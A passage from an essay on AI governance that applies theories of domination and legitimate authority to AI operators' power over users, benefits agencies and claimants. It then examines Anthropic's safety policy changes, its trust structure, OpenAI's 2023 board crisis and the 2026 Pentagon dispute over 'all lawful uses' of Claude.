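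Waiting for someone to deliberately seize power would be reckless, so the useful evidence is about the safeguards against it. Outside testers could check whether a model still refuses an unlawful order when it comes from the head of the agency using the model or from the company that built it. They could also count how many people must agree before someone can change the model's instructions. These checks are hardest to do in armed forces, because secrecy keeps most outsiders away from military systems.

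## Domination: whether power that is never abused still makes people unfree

Some philosophers hold that people who depend on an AI company are unfree because it could cut them off out of spite or slant an answer for its own benefit whenever it liked, even if it never does. They call this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will and with impunity.

The word "domination" comes from *dominus*, the Latin word for master. In ancient Rome, a free person was someone who, unlike a slave, had no master. Philosophers who build on this idea call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic. In the eighteenth century the British writer Richard Price argued that people under a master's power aren't free, however fairly and kindly the master treats them.

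### The definition and the kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave domination its best-known modern definition in *Freedom as Antipower* (1996). One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in some of the choices the other can make. The article, also published in Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder* (2010), explains each condition.

To interfere is to try, more or less intentionally, to make someone's choices worse. Force, threats and manipulation all count, but accidents and bribes don't. Refusing to help can also count, depending on what the person could normally expect. Pettit's example is a pharmacist who for no good reason refuses to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs, or who sells it only on extortionate terms. Domination requires a capacity to interfere that is ready for use, so people who would first have to organise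 themselves have only what Pettit calls virtual power.

An agent can interfere with impunity if the victim can't retaliate, no authority will punish it, and it doesn't have to justify itself to anyone. It can interfere at will if it doesn't have to wait for circumstances that would make the interference legitimate. Few people today have power that fully meets both conditions, so Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree. An employer who would have to defend a dismissal before a tribunal dominates his staff less than one who can dismiss them on a whim.

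The third condition ties domination to particular choices, since an employer may dominate an employee at work but not at home. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit adds that domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking, moving house and obtaining material resources. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

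Republicans test the definition on a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Isaiah Berlin defined negative freedom as the absence of interference by other people, which would make the slave free for as long as the master stays kind. Pettit replies that the slave still acts only with the master's permission. The master's gentle temperament doesn't reduce his power, but a code of honour reduces it a little if other people can rebuke him for breaking it, because he then no longer acts with complete impunity. An AI company's published principles might limit its power in the same way if someone can hold the company to them.

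The two views also differ about law. If freedom is non-interference, every law that restrains people, even a good one, takes away some freedom. On Pettit's account, a judge who sentences a defendant interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, as long as the law determines when she may do so and a higher court can correct her. Republicans therefore tend to worry more about unchecked private power and less about regulation.

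### A consumer, an agency and a claimant

A consumer who uses a chatbot for recipes and news can choose among several companies. Any of them could close her account or raise its price, but she could switch to another the same afternoon, and the company would lose her subscription. Hamilton describes a case with higher stakes, in which Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor and OpenAI blocked his access. Hamilton objects that a private company was making a decision about an election. The objection has some force, but Miller could have looked for another company's model, so OpenAI had less power over him than a sole supplier would have had.

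Leaving doesn't protect the consumer from a slant she can't see. Most people in the autocomplete experiments thought the biased suggestions were reasonable. Pettit says people usually know who has power over them, because money, strength and rank are easy to see, but he names hidden manipulation as an exception. A company that steered its users covertly could do so at will, and with near impunity unless outsiders tested its model.

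As an example of a consumer adapting to a company's power, Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices won't give away the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. But Pettit requires interference to be more or less intentional, and the advertiser isn't trying to spoil the proposal. The advertisements are better described as a nuisance that the man can avoid.

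A benefits agency tied to one supplier is more like the pharmacist's customer. The supplier could raise the fee, slow the service or retire the model, and the cost of switching would keep the agency from leaving. It makes no difference that the agency signed the contract freely. Republicans have always denied that consent can make slavery acceptable, and Pettit thinks how a relationship began is more or less irrelevant to whether it involves domination.

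The terms of the contract matter, because a supplier that would owe damages can't interfere with impunity. The agency's power over the supplier matters too. Pettit argues that if two parties can each punish the other for interfering, neither dominates the other. A state government can sue a supplier, exclude it from other public contracts and pass laws that bind it, but a small town's housing office can do much less.

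Even so, an agency isn't quite the right kind of victim. Pettit says that a company can dominate, but that only a person or a group of people can be dominated, not a mere corporation. Power over an agency matters because of how it affects the agency's staff and the public they serve.

That includes the claimant whose unemployment appeal the agency is deciding. Without benefits, she may have to take the first job offered instead of holding out for one in her own trade. The operator could interfere with that choice by tilting its model against claimants, and she could do little to penalise it because she has no contract with it. The agency could penalise the operator, but only if it detected the change and thought the matter worth pursuing.

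The claimant can't leave even if the agency can. Only one state's agency handles her claim, and her appeal would be over by the time it changed suppliers. The agency also has a financial reason to stay. The agency in the earlier illustration would pay $3 million to switch suppliers and plans three years ahead. Suppose a new version of the model leads to 300 uncorrected wrongful denials a year, each costing a claimant $5,000. Claimants would lose $4.5 million over the three years, so switching would be worth the cost for the agency and claimants combined. But the agency would pay the $3 million and bear none of the $4.5 million loss, so its freedom to leave protects its budget better than it protects the claimant.

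### Whether only the probability matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend freedom as non-interference and say that it already accounts for most of what worries republicans. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* summarises their claim that a person's freedom now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with her in the future. A slave whose master may turn cruel tomorrow is therefore less free than he looks. The claim also helps explain why having to flatter the master reduces the slave's freedom. If the master would punish frankness, the slave is not free to both speak frankly and keep his comforts, even if he never tries.

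Carter and Kramer concede, according to Goldwater, that this view makes interference with the slave a matter of likelihood, which depends on the facts of the case. It therefore implies that if a master were certain to stay kind and leave the slave alone, his power would not reduce the slave's freedom.

Suppose that offices serving 10 million claimants all use one operator's model, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the operator will cut off all the offices. Each claimant's risk is 0.1% a year, so on Carter and Kramer's view each loses very little freedom. The expected number of people cut off is 10,000 a year, but in any actual year either nobody loses the service or all 10 million lose it at once. There is a 97% chance that 30 years will pass without a cut-off.

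Now suppose that each claimant depends on a different supplier, with the same risk for each and no connection between them. About 10,000 people would lose the service every year. Judged by the risk alone, every claimant is as free as before, although no single company could now stop everyone's benefits. Carter and Kramer could still say that the mass cut-off does more harm, for example because no other office would have staff to spare, but that would not make it a greater loss of freedom.

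The two views also differ on the effect of a change of leadership. If a more cautious chief executive reduced the risk to one in 10,000, Carter and Kramer would count every claimant as slightly freer. Pettit wouldn't, because the new executive could do everything the old one could.

Critics say this commits republicans to worrying about things that never happen. In his 2026 paper, Pettit answers a version of this objection from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. He distinguishes agents who can interfere with someone now from those who might one day gain that power. An operator that could switch off a benefits office this afternoon has actual power over it, while a start-up that might one day buy the operator does not. The probability of harm is a reason for concern in both cases, but Pettit thinks actual power is an additional reason, however unlikely the harm is.

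Kolodny also argues that Pettit's view makes domination inescapable, since some group could always combine against anyone. Pettit replies that people who might combine don't yet form an agent that has this power. The large cloud companies, for instance, don't jointly dominate an agency merely because they could all refuse to serve it, but they would if each knew that the others would support a refusal.

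This reply deals with the charge that domination is everywhere, but it won't persuade someone who asks what is wrong with a power nobody will ever use. Pettit's case then rests on the judgment that the kind master's slave is unfree, and a reader who doesn't share that judgment has no strong reason to accept the rest. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether the two definitions identify one thing or two things that usually occur together. They probably occur together among operators, because a company that faces no penalty for interfering is more likely to interfere.

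In practice, the two views require people to find out different things. Nobody has the records needed to tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. Customers who began using Fable 5 in June 2026 had little reason to expect that it would disappear within three days. It is much easier to find out whether a contract allows a supplier to stop the service and what the supplier would owe if it did. Regulators therefore have good reason to examine powers as well as probabilities, even if Carter and Kramer are right about what freedom is.

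### Whether competition removes domination

On Pettit's view, competition for customers partly solves the problem. *Freedom in the market* (2006) argues that the republican idea of freedom supports limits on property, exchange and regulation without being hostile to commerce. In the 1996 article, he says that employers dominate their staff when there are no other jobs and nothing like a vigilant trade union to restrain the employers. It follows that other jobs weaken an employer's power, and other chatbots weaken a chatbot company's power for the same reason.

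However, competition doesn't get rid of interference. In Pettit's view, a trader who deliberately cuts prices to take a rival's customers interferes with the rival, even where everyone accepts the practice. Competition can make interference less effective, but only if the victim knows that something is wrong and can afford an alternative. The chatbot user has an affordable alternative but may not know about a hidden slant. The agency may know that its supplier is exploiting it and still find leaving too expensive.

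Hamilton makes two replies to the claim that users can simply leave. First, he argues that leaving can be extremely difficult, because escaping Google's data collection would mean giving up most of the internet, including tools needed for work. This argument applies better to Google's email and document storage than to chatbots, which are easier to replace. Second, he argues that people who leave a platform still live under the politicians and laws chosen by those who stayed. That is true, but it establishes domination only if the company can influence elections intentionally and noticeably, and the evidence from real campaigns suggests modest effects.

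Still, the second reply shows a gap in the argument from competition. Competition gives power to customers, and many of the people affected aren't customers. If a benefits agency is the customer and cares mostly about speed and cost, suppliers will compete to provide those, and claimants will benefit only if fair rulings happen to come with them.

### Automation in place of an official's discretion

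Officials can dominate people too. A referee who dislikes a claimant's manner could rule against her and record a different reason. Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that replacing such discretion with automated decisions could make people freer. Software has no will, so by Pettit's definition it can't dominate anyone. It applies the same rule to everyone, and nobody needs to flatter it or worry about its mood.

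Pettit accepts official discretion under certain conditions, such as that people can contest the decisions and that citizens have equal influence over the laws. Sparks and Jayaram think this leaves too much to the official. They give the example of police officers who may search anyone they reasonably suspect. Even if the rule was made democratically and people can complain about a search, the standard is vague and the authorities often defer to the officer. A citizen's freedom from being searched then depends partly on what the officer decides.

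One objection is that the software carries out the wishes of whoever set it up. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a general rule fixed in advance is still better than letting an official decide each case, because people know what to expect and can plan for it. But they accept that this isn't enough and add three conditions. The people's representatives, or officials acting for them, must put the system in place. Citizens must be able to contest its decisions before a person or another automated system. And it must give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's loan software would fail these conditions if customers couldn't challenge its decisions, citizens had no influence over the bank's officials, and the criteria served only the bank's interests.

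Hamilton, writing three years later, argues that algorithms already dominate people, but he calls his argument complementary to the earlier one. He agrees that automation could reduce domination under the right conditions, but says that technology companies often escape the necessary controls. They operate across borders, so no single country can hold them fully to account, and they change their products faster than legislatures can respond. He proposes explanations that users can read, more control over recommendations, and supranational bodies like the European Union. His examples come mainly from advertising and social media, so they show that the conditions are hard to meet, but not that any particular benefits office has failed to meet them.

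Nevada's tool meets them only in part. State officials chose it and the claimant can contest the ruling, but nobody outside Google can reliably check which factors influence the model, so the state can't promise that the model relies only on acceptable ones.

The argument for automation is also stronger for simpler machines. A camera at a traffic light applies a fixed rule, whereas a language model has to interpret vague rules and conflicting testimony, work that gives a referee discretion. Using a model may helpfully remove some of the referee's whims, since it won't hold a grudge against a claimant who complained last year. But the operator gains some control over how the model interprets the law. An agency that ran a fixed open-weight version itself and published the instructions it gave the model would come closer to what Sparks and Jayaram have in mind.

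They acknowledge that automation has another drawback. A claimant can blame a referee for an unfair ruling, and the referee may feel ashamed and act differently next time. It makes little sense to resent software, and its designers can say, sometimes truthfully, that they didn't foresee the result. In Nevada a referee still approves each ruling and can be blamed for it, but that matters much less if the referee has stopped reading the drafts closely.

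### Harm without a dominator

Pettit's definition requires an agent who dominates, which can be a company or another group that acts together, but not a mere system or network. The definition therefore excludes some harms that AI may cause. If ten employers use models that share an error, and all ten wrongly reject the same applicant, nobody has chosen to exclude her, and perhaps nobody could have done so at will.

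Some republicans therefore think the definition is too narrow. Sparks and Jayaram discuss an example from Dorothea Gädeke, in which an armed mugger in a sexist society could overpower any visitor to a park, man or woman. Gädeke argues that only the women suffer domination, because society would punish an attack on a man, and that the women's lower standing persists whether or not a mugger turns up. Vincent Chiao argues similarly that a law permitting slavery is wrong because it declares one person inferior to another, not because it exposes the slave to possible interference. On such views, a claimant might complain of domination simply because the rules give people like her a lower standing, whoever runs the model and whatever they could do with it.

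Pettit disagrees about the park and thinks the mugger can dominate anyone he has the opportunity to attack. But in the 2026 paper, Pettit says that an injustice may have no offender, and that the complaint should then go to the state, because the state can put things right. An applicant excluded by a shared error could reasonably ask for a rule requiring employers to check rejected applications, without accusing anyone of dominating her.

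Harm of this kind can also lead to domination in Pettit's own sense. He argues that even if old discriminatory laws that nobody can change don't themselves dominate anyone, they make it easier for some people to dominate others. Suppose nine of the ten employers reject the applicant because of the shared error and the tenth offers her a job. The tenth employer can now pay her less and threaten her with dismissal, because no other employer will hire her.

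### Which cases meet the definition

A consumer who can switch chatbots isn't dominated on price or access, but she is to some degree dominated by a company that could steer her opinions without anyone finding out. That power hardly matters when she asks for a recipe, but it matters more when she asks about an election, because political choice is a better candidate for a basic liberty than the choice of what to cook. Testing by outsiders would reduce the company's power over her even if she never read the results.

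The supplier's power over the agency counts as domination only where the contract leaves the supplier free to act and the agency can neither leave nor retaliate. A large state with good lawyers may escape domination almost entirely. In a small office with no tested alternative, the employees who must work around the supplier's decisions suffer from this power, as do the people they serve.

The claimant's case is the strongest, but it depends on what the operator knows. Pettit says that an agent who doesn't know it has the means to interfere doesn't yet have the power to do so. Google supplied Nevada with a tool for unemployment appeals, so it knows that changes to the tool can affect claimants, even if it doesn't know their names. When an office uses an operator's model through another company's application, the operator may not know that some of the requests concern benefits. Until it finds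 out, its power over those claimants is only virtual, while the company that built the application already has actual power over them.

How far such a company dominates the claimant depends on the checks on its model. If a referee reads the evidence independently and a court can correct the result, the company has little power over her. If the referee approves whatever the model drafts, few people can afford to go to court, and the agency doesn't test new versions, then all three of Pettit's conditions hold to a serious degree, even if every ruling so far has been fair.

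## Why an operator's good intentions do not settle the matter

The fifth premise in the case for public rules is that good intentions aren't enough, even if a company with this much power over claimants does mean well. Five separate arguments support this premise. None of them requires Pettit's account of freedom, so a reader who thinks the kind master's slave is free may still accept them.

### Outsiders cannot verify motives

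People can rely on an operator's good character instead of public control only if they can tell that the operator has it. When good behaviour requires little sacrifice, a sincere company and a calculating one behave alike, so customers and the public usually can't tell which they are dealing with.

Suppose a benefits office thinks its supplier is equally likely to be sincere or calculating. Every sincere company publishes a safety policy, but so do nine in ten calculating ones, because it helps sales. Seeing such a policy should therefore raise the office's confidence that the supplier is sincere only from 50% to 53%. A sacrifice is better evidence. If 80% of sincere companies would give up a big contract on principle, and 20% of calculating ones would do it for the publicity, seeing the supplier do so should raise the office's confidence from 50% to 80%. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell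 University's Tech Policy Institute, applies the same standard to Anthropic in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. She expects the real test of the company's promises to come when serving the public becomes costly.

Someone can give away a fortune and still want control. Those who trust operators can cite the promise by Anthropic's founders to donate 80% of their wealth, but that is evidence only against greed. Kreps adds that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe they are working for the good of humanity and never ask the right questions about it. An office would therefore have to test the model even if it could verify its supplier's motives, and it can do that without knowing the motives.

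### Leaders and owners change

Institutions may rely on a supplier for longer than any executive stays, and whoever runs the company next gets the same power over them. An institution that counts on the current leader's character is also counting on successors it knows nothing about.

If each of six successive leaders has a 95% chance of being trustworthy, independently of the others, the chance that all six are trustworthy is 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%. That leaves roughly a one in four chance of at least one untrustworthy leader. Independence is doubtful, because leaders often help choose their successors. If the first leader's character determined that of all the rest, the chance would stay at 95%, but a company whose first leader was untrustworthy would never have a trustworthy one.

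An operator's owners can also change, and its directors' opinion of a buyer may count for little. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 after offering far more than its directors' advisers thought the company was worth. The law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that refusing such a high offer would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate.

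A benefits office could ask its supplier for the right to cancel after a change of ownership, which OpenAI invoked against Cursor. But that right is of little use if the office has no other supplier ready.

A company can plan for succession, and Anthropic has done so in some detail. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have gone and their special voting share no longer exists. This makes a sudden takeover harder, because a hostile buyer couldn't replace all the directors at one election, but it also makes it harder to remove directors who have lost interest in the mission. Unlike citizens choosing a new government, an operator's customers have no vote on who replaces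 its leaders.

### Competition penalises restraint

Restraint slows an operator down or costs it money, and less careful rivals can use the delay to take its customers. A well-meaning company may then have to choose between restraint and its place in the market.

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to hold back a new model for six months of safety work. If both hold back, each earns $8 billion, and if both release at once, each earns $5 billion. If only one holds back, it earns $2 billion and its rival earns $10 billion. Each company earns more by releasing, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited than if both released. Caring about safety may not change the decision, because a leader who expects the rival's model to cause harm anyway will see little point in waiting, and may think the more careful company should be ahead.

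Anthropic reasoned in much this way in February 2026. Since 2023 it had described its safety policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. The company explained that if one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

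Competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped for a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such frameworks, which helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

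However, companies could afford the safeguards they copied. Anthropic says it adopted its present safeguards at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable state attackers, and that doing so will probably require help from national security agencies. The argument from competition is therefore strongest for restraints so expensive that a company adopting them would lose its competitive position, and those restraints may matter most.

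If a rule binds every competitor, restraint doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that a company with this view should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has. But a national rule doesn't bind foreign rivals. Kreps wonders whether American companies will loosen their safeguards as they face more competition from open Chinese models that answer almost anything.

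### Harm that nobody intends

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people can suffer injustice even when everyone they deal with behaves acceptably. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she describes Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't afford a flat near her job, so she looks further out and spends her savings on a car to commute. She finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, and she faces homelessness. The developer and the landlord may both have obeyed the law and treated her politely.

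In Young's account, structural injustice arises when many people pursue their own reasonable aims under accepted rules, and the combined result puts some groups at risk of deprivation or of domination by others. If such harm can occur without bad intentions, we can't rely on an operator's goodwill to prevent it.

Something similar could happen to people claiming benefits. An operator retires an expensive model, and the company that built the benefits application picks a cheaper replacement that does well on average. The agency has a long queue, so it cuts the time its referees spend on each draft. The new model is worse at following testimony given through an interpreter, and the referees no longer have time to catch its mistakes. Claimants who speak little English start losing appeals they should win, although each of the three organisations had a decent reason for what it did.

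Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, recommends starting from the people subject to power, as Young did, and asking which options they need. This makes it easier to notice harm by omission. Some options, such as being married or having a credit record, exist only if an institution recognises them, so the institution can deny them without forbidding anything. One of Jørgensen's examples is that American women could not get credit in their own names until 1974. An appeals form with no way to submit a witness's handwritten letter could shut out evidence in the same way, probably because its designer never thought of such letters.

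This harm may be a reason to control operators even though it doesn't come from a decision by any one of them. An operator can change its model for everyone at once, so it may be able to repair a harm that it didn't cause by itself. Young separated blame for the past from responsibility for putting things right, and thought that people with more power over a process bear more of that responsibility. A well-meaning operator would accept that responsibility if it knew about the problem. But the claimants who lost aren't its customers, so it may never hear from them unless a rule requires someone to collect and publish the results of appeals.

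### Deciding well does not give a right to decide

Authority is the right to decide for others. A neighbour may know more about raising children than the parents next door, but that doesn't entitle him to set their children's bedtime.

Lazar judges any power by what its holders use it for, how they use it, and who they are. Holders must pursue justified ends. They must follow legitimate procedures, which limit their decisions and let the people affected hold them to those limits. They must also have proper authority, which in his view comes from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. He applies the standards of procedure and authority most strictly to governing, which he defines as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community.

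He uses an example to explain why good ends aren't enough. Suppose A governs B, C and D and always uses the power well. If no procedure makes A do so, the other three still risk wrongful interference by A. If A also decides alone what counts as using power well, and they can't influence the decision, they aren't A's equals and don't govern themselves.

Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, does well on two of the standards. Lazar finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But the board's power comes from Facebook's decision to create it, so he concludes it has no authority to govern.

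The same can be true of a benefits tool. Suppose an operator trains its model to give claimants the benefit of the doubt when an employer's records are missing, and this produces fairer rulings. But legislators and courts should decide who must prove what in an unemployment appeal, and none of them authorised a software company to change those rules.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski criticizes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed course after researchers protested, but Konwinski thinks the deeper mistake was that the company's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make". The example is less clear than he suggests, since businesses don't normally have to help rivals copy their products. The secrecy is easier to condemn, because users who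 don't know about a restriction can't contest it.

Many private decisions need no democratic approval. A newspaper editor, for example, can choose the front page without a town vote. Lazar accepts that people may decide as they like within a domain that is properly their own, so the disagreement is about how far an operator's domain extends. It probably includes a chatbot's tone but not the interpretation of benefits law. Lazar's general framework gives little help with the cases in between.

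Operators can also say that their users have agreed to the terms and may leave. MacInnes reports in *Algorithms and the justification of power* that Lazar answered this in a seminar much as Hamilton does. Lazar also denied that the existence of better companies excuses a worse one, because the better ones would then be subsidising its bad behaviour. This argument seems too strong for ordinary services, since a rude restaurant needs no public mandate if there is a polite one next door. It is more convincing in the claimant's case, because she can't choose another company's model for her appeal.

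Another defence is that operators, unlike states, don't force anyone to do anything. Lazar responds by imagining Pre-Emptopolis, a place where software makes every forbidden act impossible. Its residents don't have to obey laws or fear penalties, but they could still ask what gives the designers the right to decide which acts are possible.

Lazar makes an exception for emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to prevent something terrible. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos might qualify, if the model is as dangerous as the company claims. But Lazar expects such emergencies to be rare. An operator that could declare one at any time, and for any length of time, would escape the standards altogether.

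### What operators' own restraints bind

Operators have tried to limit their own power through policies, trusts and unusual boards. How much these are worth depends on what they bind, who can change them, and whether they have held under pressure.

Anthropic's promise to pause bound only Anthropic, and less firmly than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection. The company could also rewrite the policy. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to protect its mission; nobody else has to agree. Anthropic removed the promise even though, by its own account, the situation it feared,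 in which it paused and careless rivals overtook it, had not yet arisen.

Anthropic replaced the promise with narrower ones. It will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. It publishes safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding, and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and has let the Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

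Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to think that an honest account of the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also mention a flaw in the old policy, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures. The change may have been honest and sensible, but anyone who had relied on the promise had no say in its removal.

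The Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to alter. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees, whom the company has tried to keep free of any financial interest in it. They control a special share that earns nothing but lets them choose directors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the charter as it stood before the company went public, concludes that Anthropic can't take away the Trust's powers while that share exists. Anthropic changed its share structure for the listing, so parts of that conclusion may no longer hold.

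In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board, but the Trust has limited control over that majority. Boston 25 News explains that the Trust elects three of the seven directors outright. Other shareholders elect three more, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis concludes that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the board. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves and would need directors willing to do it.

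Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by their character, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use their joint share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so any four can decide.

No public dispute has yet shown whether the trustees would remove a director whom the founders wanted to keep. If one comes, the company's financial commitments will make it harder for the trustees to act. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and other infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At the end of September it held $131.8 billion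 in cash and short-term investments. If the trustees wanted a long pause, the company would have to keep paying for computers that were bringing in less revenue.

OpenAI's board did face such a test in November 2023. Its directors, who had no duty to increase profits, fired Sam Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he was chief executive again five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't run the company without people who wanted him back. Employees' ability to refuse, which can restrain a leader, protected Altman here. This doesn't prove that the directors were right to fire him.

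Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen there. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, was less sure when interviewed for TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. An investor would probably hope that Israel was right, but someone who wants a check on the company's leaders might hope that he was wrong, because a trust that can never cause a crisis may not be able to stop a determined chief executive either.

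In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and a nonprofit foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and obtained commitments about safety and the foundation's control. OpenAI can't rewrite those commitments as freely as its own policies, because public officials can object. No open conflict between the foundation and the company's managers has yet tested the arrangement, and its value to the public depends partly on how closely the officials watch.

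In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could help a lot with verification, since they could report on what a company does without having to judge its motives. But each pledge binds only the company that made it, which can withdraw it. The pledges will face a serious test when an evaluator wants to publish something damaging or thinks a release should wait. Even excellent evaluators would be there at the company's invitation, so by Lazar's standard they could improve its procedures but could not give it authority.

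### The case for private discretion

Good character still matters, because no set of rules covers everything. A contract can require a model to be right nine times out of ten, but it can't list every way a summary might mislead a referee. Anthropic's own rules set a threshold for dangerous knowledge of biology, but its tests could not show whether some models had passed it. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A more cynical company could have used the same results to justify weaker safeguards without breaking any rule. Customers therefore have good reason to prefer a supplier with a record of careful judgment, even if the law also regulates it.

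A company that can refuse a government's demands may also protect people from that government. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the iPhone of a man who had taken part in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused to write the software this required, arguing that it would endanger other users. The government dropped the case after finding another way in. This kind of refusal could become more important if AI replaces officials who might have refused. Jørgensen notes that automated censorship, for example, depends less on the cooperation of minor officials.

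Dispersed power also limits the damage any one holder can do. Suppose three operators each have a 10% chance of abusing their position in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that all three do so in the same year is 1 in 1,000, whereas a single authority with the same weakness would fail everyone one year in ten. But with three operators, at least one will abuse its position in about 27% of years. Dispersal is still better if customers can move to an honest operator, but worse if they can't. Konwinski wants to disperse power further through a public research commons with its own computing resources, so that scientists could work on advanced AI without joining one of a few companies.

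These are strong reasons against handing operators' discretion to officials, but weaker reasons against requiring operators to give notice, explain refusals and accept review by an independent court, because such rules needn't give a minister control of any model. A company's freedom to refuse doesn't always serve the public, since the company could also use it to block a lawful policy that voters had chosen. A statute could protect suppliers that refuse unlawful orders and let a court decide quickly which orders are unlawful. Without such a statute, the outcome depends largely on whether the government or the company needs the other more.

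## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a dispute over who decides how an embedded model is used

A conflict of this kind broke out in early 2026. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow two uses. The government told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a risk to national security. Two courts then ruled on that label under different laws and reached opposite conclusions.

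Most of the known facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The two sides disputed few of these facts.

### Military use of Claude from 2024

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the data company Palantir, according to Lin's earlier preliminary injunction ruling. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models made for national security work. Defence contractors have also built Claude into products they sell to the government. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă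 Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader.

Anthropic had little practical control over what the department did with these models. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when a user asks for something harmful. Claude Gov only records risk scores for prompts, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't change a model or shut it down after delivery.

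Apart from the model's training, Anthropic relied on a usage policy that was purely contractual. The version for the department allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. Anthropic might never have found out if the department had broken these terms.

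### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

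The term would have let the government, rather than Anthropic, decide how the department could use Claude. Anthropic's policy barred some uses that the law allows. Under Hegseth's term, only the law would limit how Claude was used, and the department's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what the law allows. A court might overrule them later, but people who don't know they are being surveilled rarely sue.

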